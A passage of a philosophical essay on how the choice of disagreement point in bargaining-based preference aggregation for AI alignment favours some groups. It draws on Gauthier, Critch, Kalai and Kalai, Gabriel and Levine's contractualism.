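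An AI might operate for decades, so the designers would be comparing its results with a forecast of the world without it. If North would have conquered the rest of South by then, South's fallback is close to nothing, and power still decides the baseline. If the future without the AI would be terrible for everyone, a slightly less terrible one counts as an improvement.

One attempt to repair the random-dictator baseline combines it with the baseline of a world without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A person drawn by lot still decides, but may choose only Pareto improvements on that world, which make at least one person better off and no one worse off. A fanatic who won the draw could not have anyone tortured, because the victims would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

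Cederborg replied that this rule could leave nothing to choose from. In one of his examples, a man called Gregg thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. Gregg would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, and he isn't saying so to get a better offer. Steve, whom Gregg considers a heretic, would rather have no AI than one that punishes him. Any AI will either punish Steve or leave him alone, so one of the two men will always be worse off by his own standards. Two such people among billions are enough to rule out every option. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg concludes that anything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, would make things worse for someone in a large group, and he calls the proposal incoherent.

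That may be too strong. If nobody has built the AI yet, the rule clearly forbids building it. But then Gregg decides the matter for everyone, including people whose lives the AI would have saved. If the AI already exists, it can't satisfy him by doing nothing, because that is what he objects to.

A commenter who discussed the case with Cederborg doubted that fanatics are so inflexible, since they already trade with people they consider heretics. In their example, nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and a button can produce 20 more. The fanatic dislikes a heretic's getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If he gets 11 of the new cakes and the heretics get 1 each, he gains 11 − 9, or 2, and each heretic gains 1. This is a Pareto improvement, although the fanatic gets more than half of the new cakes because of his hatred. If he minded the heretics' cakes nine times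 as much, he would need at least 18 of the 20 to be no worse off.

The commenter estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that people like Gregg would rule out every improvement. Cederborg answered that no offer to Gregg would remove his objection, because it concerns what kind of AI determines the future, not what he gets out of it. Cederborg also thought that if such people were left out of the calculation, the most influential people would be those who can only just be won over, and what they demand in return might be the conditions other people have to live under.

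Cederborg's own rule, which ignores people's hostile preferences about one another, would remove Gregg's veto. But the designers would then no longer judge whether Gregg is worse off by his own standards, and they would need a moral reason to treat his standards differently from Steve's.

### Protected boundaries

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch traced the difficulty to a gap in utility theory. Because utility has no natural zero, a person's preferences don't determine which outcome she should treat as her fallback. Game theory can't supply a fallback by predicting how people will behave either, because many patterns of behaviour can be stable when people deal with each other repeatedly. Critch suggested that the boundaries of living systems could provide the missing point. He means something like a membrane, physical or mental, that separates a living thing from its surroundings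 and isn't just a matter of that thing's own opinion. Bodies, minds and territories all have such boundaries.

The standard bargaining solutions treat the disagreement point as a constant. Critch objects that what people get outside a negotiation often depends on what happens in it. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business meeting, you might have him arrested instead of going home.

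The farmers' fallbacks can shift in this way too. If A would respond to B walking out of the talks by burning 4 of his 6 units of grain, and would lose 1 unit of her own in doing so, then B's real fallback is 2 and hers is 1. Bargaining from (1, 2) gives A 7.5 and B 8.5, instead of 6 and 10. B can count on his 6 units only if something keeps A away from his barn, such as a wall, a constable or a custom she respects. Critch's example of such protection is a person's home, which people can usually return to after a failed negotiation and find as they left it.

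Designers could therefore start from what each person would have if everyone stayed within their own boundaries. For the farmers, this is the no-interaction baseline of (2, 6). It favours people who can live well on what they already own, and it gives nothing to people whose main talent is raiding.

It also requires the designers to know which boundaries count. Critch asks what protections already exist when a negotiation begins. That is a factual question, but the answer depends on who held power in the past. North's present border includes the mining province, and the law once protected slave owners against anyone who came onto their land to free the people held there. The designers can exclude these cases by asking which boundaries *ought* to have protection, but they are then deciding what people are entitled to.

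Some of these decisions are easy, since hardly anyone would deny protection to a person's body. It is harder to say whether a fence around the best land in the valley deserves the same protection, and Gauthier and Torek disagreed about this in Eve's case. One reader of Critch's post observed that boundaries need holes to be useful. A body has to take in food, and a house has to let in air. Designers who protect houses must therefore decide whether smoke from a neighbour's chimney is a violation or just part of living near other people.

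Critch has suggested that we might regard people as having agreed to a set of boundaries without meeting, because each can work out what the others would accept. Cederborg thinks no such agreement is possible in a group that includes people like Gregg, for the same reason that nothing the AI does can suit both Gregg and Steve.

Another comment on Critch's post describes how boundaries might give way in stages. The parties first try to strike a bargain that respects everyone's boundaries. If they fail, they move a step from trade towards conflict and try again, with tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If that fails too, they escalate further, perhaps until they can no longer tell how good or bad the outcomes are.

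This makes it hard to use the outermost boundary as a baseline. Suppose the farmers' first talks start from (2, 6), but both know that a breakdown would lead to raids and then to a second round of talks from (4, 2). A would get 9 units in the second round, so she will refuse the 6 offered in the first. B can expect only 7 there, so he may as well agree to (9, 7) at once. The boundary around his farm improves his terms only if something stops A from escalating, or if she would lose more by escalating than the 3 units she would gain.

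### What each party could secure by force

Designers who don't expect boundaries to hold could start from the conflict, using Nash's 1953 model. As with the farmers' mutual threats, each party commits to the threat that will bring it the best terms, and the two threats together set the disagreement point.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the approach with two hot-dog vendors. Every day, each vendor goes either to the airport, which has 80 customers, or to the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally. The table shows their profits in dollars, with Vendor 1's first.

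| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, since each earns more there whatever the other does. They make $400 in total, but they could make $680 if Vendor 1 went to the beach and Vendor 2 went to the airport.

If the vendors can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai find the terms by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the vendors aim for the largest total and share it equally, which gives them $340 each. In the competitive part, Vendor 1 tries to make half the difference between their profits, (u1 − u2)/2, as large as possible, and Vendor 2 tries to make it as small as possible. Both go to the beach, so the result is (300 − 100)/2, or 100. Adding the two parts gives what Kalai and Kalai call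 the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive":

(340 + 100, 340 − 100) = (440, 240)

To reach it, Vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays Vendor 2 $160 to work at the airport. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that the main theories in which the parties choose their threats all give this result for two people who can pay each other. The table of profits determines the disagreement point, so nobody has to supply one.

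The coco value can look fair. In another of their examples, one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3. He does so and the other pays him $2, so each ends up $1 better off.

But the method also rewards the ability to do damage. So far, Vendor 1 has only threatened to go to the beach, which he would do anyway. Suppose he could also play music there so loud that it would cost him $20 in sales and Vendor 2 $60. Carrying out this threat would leave them with (280, 40), so the competitive part rises from 100 to 120. The coco value becomes (460, 220), which gives Vendor 1 $20 more than before, even though he never plays the music.

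This follows from one of the conditions Kalai and Kalai use to justify the value, that an extra option can never make a player worse off. They think it natural for an arbitrator to reward players for revealing their options, since this helps everyone find the largest total. That makes sense if the extra option is a third place to sell hot dogs, but the music adds nothing to the total.

North could do the same by threatening a blockade that would leave North 5 units worse off and South 15. The disagreement point moves from (30, 10) to (25, −5), and the bargain gives (65, 35) instead of (60, 40). If South had no money for ships and North did, the AI would turn that difference into a permanently larger share for North. Both countries, like the farmers with their wall and ladders, would also have reason to arm before the designers measured their strength.

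The best argument for starting from power is that strong parties will reject anything worse than they could get alone, and an agreement without them may be worthless. If North could build an AI by itself and end up with 55 units, it would have no self-interested reason to join a project that gave it 50. But this argument doesn't show that gains should be measured from what each party could get alone. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargains in which groups of parties could break away. In their solution, what a group could get by leaving limits which agreements are possible, but it isn't the baseline for measuring gains.

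The same distinction changes North's share considerably. If North's 55 units are its disagreement utility and South's is 10, an equal split of the gain gives (72.5, 27.5). If the 55 units are only a minimum, the (60, 40) division based on present holdings already meets it, and an equal division would have to shift only to (55, 45). North would accept any of these three divisions. The blockade would leave North with 25 units, so it gives North no reason to turn down 50 and doesn't raise the minimum.

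The calculation is harder with more than two parties, since any group might combine against the rest. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) think it reasonable to expect players who can pay each other to maximise their total and divide it according to their threat powers. Neyman and Kohlberg (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, use a value that sets every group against everyone outside it. The value reflects both a player's ability to inflict losses on others and the losses the player would suffer by doing so. A blockade that took 20 units from North and 15 from South would be useless to North as a threat, because it would narrow the gap between them.

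Measuring power also involves choices. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) compares two ways of extending such values to games with many steps. In some games, no group smaller than the whole can make an effective threat, and a method that looks at the entire game gives all players equal shares. A method that recalculates the shares at every step can still give more to a player who can steer the game towards valuable situations. Designers would have to decide whether to count the ability to threaten or the ability to steer as power. The coco value also assumes that each extra dollar matters as much as the last, which is roughly true of a day's takings from hot dogs but not of a share in everything a superintelligence could produce.

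A power baseline doesn't depend on anyone's view of what people deserve. It gives the most to whoever can do the most harm while losing the least themselves, and people who can do no harm get only what is left after the others use their threats. The Greens would fare as badly under it as they did with the Hobbists among the Purples.

### Equal shares

Starting from equality removes the advantage of the strong but, as with the farmers, it openly rests on a judgement about people's claims. Designers also have to decide who should be equal, and in what. If North and South start with the same amount, they reach (50, 50). If South has four times as many people and each person gets the same share of the 100 units, North gets 20 and South gets 80. North would then refuse to take part, because it has 30 without the AI.

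An equal start doesn't guarantee an equal result either. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two parties divide a pie, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. The first values every extra slice equally. The second is more cautious about risk, and her utility is the square root of her share. If the first gets x, Nash's rule maximises x√(1 − x), which gives him two thirds of the pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him about 62 per cent. Both parties started with nothing, but the cautious one gets less because she has more to lose from holding out for a large share. Designers who want equal shares have to impose them directly, or allow only trades that both sides prefer to an equal division.

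Another kind of equality gives each person a separate domain to run as they like. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, would give each person an individual utopia based on what they would want on reflection, with an AI advocate acting for them. A few rules would apply everywhere, including bans on unwanted torture and on using a utopia as a weapon. Roko points out that people who live far apart rarely need the police to protect them from each other, and thinks most human conflict could become a simpler negotiation over how to divide resources. That negotiation needs a baseline too, since separating people doesn't determine how large each domain should be.

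People who mainly want control over their own surroundings do well under this arrangement. Those who care about what happens everywhere do worse, and a fanatic who wants to punish his neighbours could no longer reach them. Cederborg doubts that the rules would work, even if the system enforced them perfectly. In his example, the advocate of a man with beliefs like Gregg's wants to punish Steve but can't harm him directly, so it creates OldSteve, a version of Steve as he might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist and gladly consents to being created. He then suffers horribly because of the way his own mind works, without anyone torturing him. Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as himself in a relevant sense.

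Roko answered that the advocate should not be able to know that Steve exists. Cederborg replied that a rule against this trick would not stop a clever AI from finding others that no human had thought of. He would rather prevent advocates from adopting hostile preferences.

Roko also suggested a "simulated war". Anyone could stop an activity in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as the activity uses, and the system would then destroy both amounts. Both sides would have a strong reason to negotiate because both would lose resources. But this gives an advantage to people who need very little. Cederborg imagines ten people with modest needs who dislike nine others. If everyone has 1 unit, the ten can spend 9 of their 10 units to destroy everything the nine have, and still live on the last unit. They could also threaten to do this to make others change how they live. A majority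 of 55 per cent could do the same to everyone else and have a tenth of all resources left. Equal shares don't prevent threats if the rules let people spend their shares on harming others.

*Stratified Utopia* divides the universe by kinds of value instead of by persons. Earth and the regions closest to it satisfy ordinary human wishes, and regions further out satisfy increasingly exotic ones. Ordinary wishes need only a tiny part of the universe, so this arrangement could satisfy many people better than equal shares would. Someone who wants a house and a garden has little use for distant galaxies. But the arrangement gives most of the universe to people with unusual and very large ambitions, and anyone who thinks she owns an equal share could ask them for compensation.

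Equal shares also depend on who counts as a person. Roko expects that many people would fill their utopias with others who rank below them. He discusses a man who lives in a volcano lair with companions created to enjoy serving him. They consent, but Roko thinks the arrangement may still harm them. Yet banning it would deprive them of lives they would have been glad to have. If each companion receives an equal share of resources, the man can take resources from strangers by creating more companions who will spend their shares as he wishes. Companions who receive nothing have no domain of their own to go to if they want to leave his.

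## Does the objection count against AI aggregation as it counts against Gauthier?

Present holdings, protected boundaries, force and equal shares each favour somebody, so a developer who combines preferences by bargaining seems to face the same objection as Gauthier. Applied to AI, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The outcome of the bargain depends on the disagreement point.
2. People's preferences do not determine the disagreement point.
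3. To choose one, the developer must either judge what people are entitled to or defer to the power they have.
4. Doing either means taking a side where moral views disagree.
5. So the procedure is not neutral between moral views.

### How strong are the premises?

The disagreement point matters most when people want opposite things, and much less when one option suits nearly everyone. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, response Z is worth 0.9 to every annotator, while X is worth 1 to the first half of them and nothing to the second. Nash's rule selects Z when the disagreement point is (0, 0), and still does when it is (0.8, 0.1), although the first half then starts far ahead. Moving from Z towards X would give the first half only 0.1 for every 0.9 the second half lost, so the rule keeps selecting Z until one half's gain from it is more than nine times the other's. One response probably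 suits nearly everyone when the request is to fix a spreadsheet, but probably not when it is for an opinion on abortion.

Preferences don't determine the disagreement point either, because utility has no natural zero. A developer could ask people which disagreement point they prefer, but Farmer A would choose the mutual threats and Farmer B would choose no interaction. The developer would then need another rule to combine their answers, and a bargaining rule would need its own disagreement point. Facts can help when the parties could really walk away, as North could if it could build an AI by itself. But groups of annotators never negotiate, so there is usually no fact about what they would have if negotiations failed.

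A proposal can also use a baseline without arguing for it. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to approximate the agreements that the affected people would reach, by following simple rules in ordinary cases and simulating a bargain in unusual ones. They suggest the Nash product as the ideal and measure each person's gain from a "non-cooperative baseline", but do not specify how to find it. They also say that a contract should leave each person better off than the best she could do without it, and that she must agree without being deceived, manipulated or coerced. If Farmer A's best option without an agreement is to raid, she starts with 4 units. To decide whether an agreement with a known raider is free from coercion, a developer would need the kind of judgement that Gauthier tried to supply with his proviso.

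Levine and colleagues tested language models on cases such as whether an AI agent may open a research collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach the collaborator to ask. In the hard cases, breaking the usual rule would benefit everyone involved, and the model had to recognise that the person the rule protects would consent. The cases therefore started from that person's existing rights. Models that simulated a bargain matched the researchers' answers almost perfectly. This suggests that models can find an agreement from a given starting point, but the experiment didn't test whether that starting point is right.

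The claim that a developer must judge entitlements or defer to power is incomplete, because a developer can also choose a baseline for convenience. Zhong and colleagues measured gains from the lowest possible reward partly because it was easy to compute. A developer who chooses for this reason may have no view about what anyone deserves and no wish to reward the strong. But the choice can still favour one group by accident, and convenience gives the other group no reason to accept the result.

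Whether a baseline can be neutral depends on what neutrality means. No baseline is neutral in its effects, because none affects everyone equally. But a developer might find one that is neutral in its justification, meaning that people with very different moral views could all support it, each for their own reasons. The argument that any choice of baseline must take a moral side does not rule this out, so its conclusion follows only if no such baseline exists.

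### Whom does a developer have to convince?

Gauthier was trying to give someone who rejects morality a reason to accept it. If she has to accept a moral judgement before the bargaining starts, she can refuse, and his argument fails. Developers don't have to persuade such a person. They can assume that torture is wrong, or that everyone's interests matter, and still have a use for bargaining, because people who share these assumptions disagree about much else. A moral premise in the disagreement point therefore defeats Gauthier's project but not a developer's, although the developer still has to defend the premise.

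Some of the main writers on AI and moral disagreement accept this task. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on those who remained unconvinced. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles without moral agreement. The approaches he considers start from the conviction that people are free and equal, which someone who thinks a priesthood should decide for everyone would reject. Gabriel states this conviction openly and concludes that AI researchers cannot set moral questions aside.

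In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards that people negotiate, instead of maximising a total of everyone's preferences. They cite Gauthier for the idea that an agreement may be fair if everyone benefits relative to a fair initial bargaining position, though they lean towards a more demanding test, that nobody could reasonably reject the standards. They think agreement is appealing because it avoids the need for a universal account of which consequences are better or worse. Two groups can indeed accept a rule without ranking its consequences on a common scale, but they still need some account of which initial positions are fair.

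The objection counts against anyone who claims the procedure is neutral. Newberry and Ord came close to claiming this when they called their moral parliament a "value-neutral crucible". A company would make the same mistake if it announced that its model simply reflects what people want, even though one group's share of the result depends on a constant that an engineer added to the scores.

A developer's aim is closer to Gauthier's when the developer needs powerful parties to cooperate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that negotiated standards are more practical than maximising everyone's preferences, because they don't depend on unrealistic benevolence and can benefit actors who are largely self-interested. But a self-interested North would still stay out if it could do better by building an AI alone. Somebody would then have to appeal to North's sense of fairness, make staying out less attractive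 in some other way, or change the terms.

People with little power have a different complaint, which is that they may be subject to a bargain they took no part in, for example if a bank or a government uses the AI system to make decisions about them. Gauthier's sceptic can at least reject his argument. So although a moral premise does less damage to the developer's project than to Gauthier's, the developer has more reason to justify that premise to the people the system affects.

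### Defending the premise openly

One way to do this is to state the moral judgement the system relies on and argue for it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on aligning AI with diverse values, take this approach to what an AI may do. They want developers to train AI to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this combination a non-negotiable floor and would adapt the system to people's differing values only above it. The limits work like constraints in an optimisation problem, so no amount of user approval can justify an exception. For example, a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

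Kazeev and Phan doubt that negotiation could replace the floor, because negotiation among people with harmful values may end up endorsing those values. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that represented this view wherever it was common would endorse a practice that the AI companies publicly disavow. Kazeev and Phan note that leading proposals for reflecting diverse values already include some limits, and they want developers to defend these limits as moral commitments, not as temporary exceptions.

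A floor removes some possible agreements but doesn't set the disagreement point. In the chatbot example, a bargain between groups A and B gave (5, 5) when it started from (0, 0) and (7, 3) when it started from the old model. Both groups' preferred styles could be accurate, honest and lawful, so the floor would allow either result. The floor could still affect the result indirectly. Group B lost 2 points when the developer measured its gains from an offensive response that nobody proposed to use. If that response were also false, the floor would exclude it, and measuring from the worst permitted response could give (5, 5) again.

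Critics may object that the floor comes from one culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor has a standard outside people's preferences. The accuracy of a statement can be checked against reality, and the competence of advice against its outcomes. This reply is much stronger for accuracy than it would be for a baseline, because no measurement can show whether B's better land entitles him to start with 6 units. By their own test, an AI should adapt to different values on a question without such a standard, provided that either answer respects the floor.

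A developer can still defend a baseline by moral argument. The argument against counting threats is good, since a person who threatens to burn a neighbour's grain has done nothing to deserve a larger share of the harvest. People can also contest an argument that is made openly. Kazeev and Phan point out that in practice "aligned to aggregate preference" means aligned with whichever people a company happened to sample with its annotation budget, and hardly anyone outside the company can examine that choice. But stating a premise openly doesn't make it acceptable to people who reject it, and if the AI is powerful enough, they may be unable to avoid its effects.

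### Finding a starting point that many views accept

Gabriel hopes to avoid imposing values by using what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. His main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights promote welfare. He also cites justifications for human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

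A consensus of this kind could rule out some baselines. Most moral traditions forbid robbing people and burning their crops, so their followers could agree that nobody should gain in a bargain from raids or threats. For the two farmers, this would remove the baselines that give A 9 or 10 of the 16 units. Equal starts would still give her 8, the custom of helping a poorer neighbour would give her 7, and the no-interaction baseline would give her 6. The consensus would narrow the range of results from 4 units to 2, but people could still disagree about which of the remaining baselines to use.

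Gabriel notices the same limit in human rights. Negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but leave many questions open. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would settle more of these questions but have less support. He finds a similar pattern in a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including fairness, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Two people who both want a fair AI may therefore choose different baselines, if one only wants it to avoid biased procedures and the other also wants it to share the benefits more equally.

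The survey also found that companies and private industry produced the largest share of the documents, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. Agreement among the people who wrote them is therefore weak evidence of what everyone affected by AI would accept. But a partial consensus can still be useful. Ruling out threats removes the baselines that most reward people for harming others, and it requires much less agreement than a full theory of property would.

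### Leaving the choice to a legitimate body

If several baselines remain, a public body could choose one. According to Gabriel, voting can give principles legitimacy because people have then actively endorsed them, not just received good arguments for them. A vote can bind people in a way that a developer's judgement can't. A losing voter may think the chosen baseline is wrong and still accept that the majority had the right to choose it.

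Institutions already make decisions of this kind. Levine and colleagues mention legislatures that negotiate rules, public health bodies that decide how to weigh different people's welfare when resources are limited, and citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the population deliberates and recommends a policy. They suggest taking rules for AI systems directly from democratic processes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think new bodies with legitimate authority over AI may also be needed, because people cannot collectively endorse standards without some way to act collectively.

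Somebody must first decide who belongs to the body. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a worldwide consensus on principles for AI has real value only if it comes from inclusive discussion, and the principles are legitimate only if people already have a recognised right to discuss and influence them. Suppose North and South vote on how to divide the 100 units that their AI will produce, and South has four times as many people. If each person has a vote, South's majority could choose equal shares per person, which would give North 20 units. If each country has a vote, they may tie, and if present holdings then remain the baseline, North gets 60.

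The tie shows that a public body may need its own disagreement point. When a legislature cannot agree, the existing law usually stays in force. Likewise, the developer's default may stay in place if an assembly cannot agree about an AI system, so anyone who likes the default can gain by blocking a decision. Gabriel recognises that choosing a voting procedure could lead to a regress. In practice, existing constitutions stop the regress, but some of them reflect past conquests.

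A legitimate body can also choose badly. Kazeev and Phan observe that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that the legitimacy of a process is separate from the quality of the norms it produces. This is a good reason to limit what the body may decide, but not to leave the decision to a company, which can also be wrong and has less authority. Gabriel allows for combining approaches. For example, a widely accepted ban on rewarding threats could set the limits within which a public body chooses.

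### Can a rule do without a disagreement point?

Developers could avoid this choice by using a rule that doesn't measure gains from a disagreement point. Suppose an AI system can follow one of three policies, and two people, A and B, score them as follows.

| Policy | A's score | B's score | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

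Adding the scores selects P. If we double all of B's scores, which changes only the unit in which we record her preferences, the sums become 12, 14 and 15, and the rule selects R. So adding utilities requires a common unit, which the preferences themselves do not provide.

Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support adding utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that if the AI and all the people satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem also requires the people to have the same beliefs. It doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial chooser should suppose she is equally likely to be anyone. But doubling B's scores has the same effect as doubling her weight, so equal weights have no definite meaning until someone chooses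 a common unit.

People can sometimes make such comparisons with confidence. If wearing a mask would inconvenience one person slightly and save another from severe illness, nearly everyone would give the illness more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this case to show that comparison is sometimes possible, but they insist that it needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply.

A rule that chooses the policy with the best result for the worst-off person selects Q, where the lower score is 4. Adding 6 to all of B's scores changes none of her preferences, but the lower scores become 7, 6 and 3, and the rule then selects P. The rule therefore needs comparable levels to identify who is worse off. Gabriel thinks people behind a veil of ignorance might want AI to give priority to those who have least. In a strong version of this idea, an AI would count as aligned only if it benefited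 the world's worst-off people. A developer could identify them by income or health, which are easier to compare than utility, but would then have to decide which matters more.

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), Nash's rule selects Q, and neither change to B's scores affects this as long as her disagreement utility is changed in the same way. Measuring from a disagreement point lets bargaining rules avoid comparing different people's utilities. Rules that add utilities or favour the worst-off make those comparisons, so they don't need a disagreement point. But a developer who uses one of these rules still takes a position on fallbacks. If B would have 3 without the AI, adding the scores still selects P and leaves her with 1, so the developer is treating her fallback as giving her no claim.

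Voting uses only the order in which people rank the options, so it needs neither a common unit nor comparable levels, but it does need a list of options and a list of voters. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual way of training a reward model behaves like the Borda rule, under which a response does well if annotators tend to prefer it to other responses on the list. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer response P to response R and the rest prefer R, so P wins. Now add a copy of R with a spelling mistake, which everyone likes slightly less than R. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer P to each of the other two responses. Only 40 per cent prefer R to P, but all annotators prefer R to its copy, so R averages 70 per cent and wins.

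Nobody's opinion of P or R has changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a practical danger, because language models often generate many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions may have little to do with what people prefer. Many developers instead record only which response the majority prefers in each pair. In the example, P then wins again, because the majority prefers it in both of its pairs. The choice of method therefore decides whether the 60 per cent or the 40 per cent get their way.

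### What could a developer report?

Each of these rules needs an input that people's preferences don't supply, so a developer could at least publish the input it chose. For a bargaining rule, this means stating the disagreement point in words that the affected groups can understand. Many people who couldn't object to "the minimum of the estimated reward function" could object once told that the system treats them as having gained whenever its response is better than the worst one imaginable. The developer should also give its reason, because people may accept a baseline if the developer chose it to protect services they rely on, but reject the same baseline if the developer chose it for convenience.

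The most useful addition would show how the results change from other starting points. Suppose both groups score the best response at 9 out of 10 for nine tenths of prompts, while the remaining tenth are contested and give A and B scores of (5, 5) from one baseline and (7, 3) from another. If the developer applies the rule to each prompt separately, B's average score is 8.6 from the first baseline and 8.4 from the second. This small difference in averages hides a two-fifths drop in B's score on contested prompts, so the developer should report those prompts separately.

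Results for the whole population can be just as misleading. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall figure of 50 per cent. Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone who claims to represent diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success. Results for smaller groups can reveal such errors but are less certain because they depend on fewer people, so a developer should report that uncertainty too.

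A system that simulates a new bargain for each unusual case, as Levine and colleagues propose, would use too many disagreement points to list. But its developer could publish the rule for setting them, with a sample of cases where a different rule would have changed the decision. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with its rationale and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, a practice that would also suit a baseline.

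Publishing comparisons won't help much if the developer chooses only convenient ones. In the chatbot example, starting from the old model and starting from each group's worst response both gave (7, 3). A report that compared only these two would suggest that the baseline makes no difference, and B's members wouldn't learn from it that an equal start would have given them 5. Developers could reduce this risk by letting each group name a baseline for the comparison.
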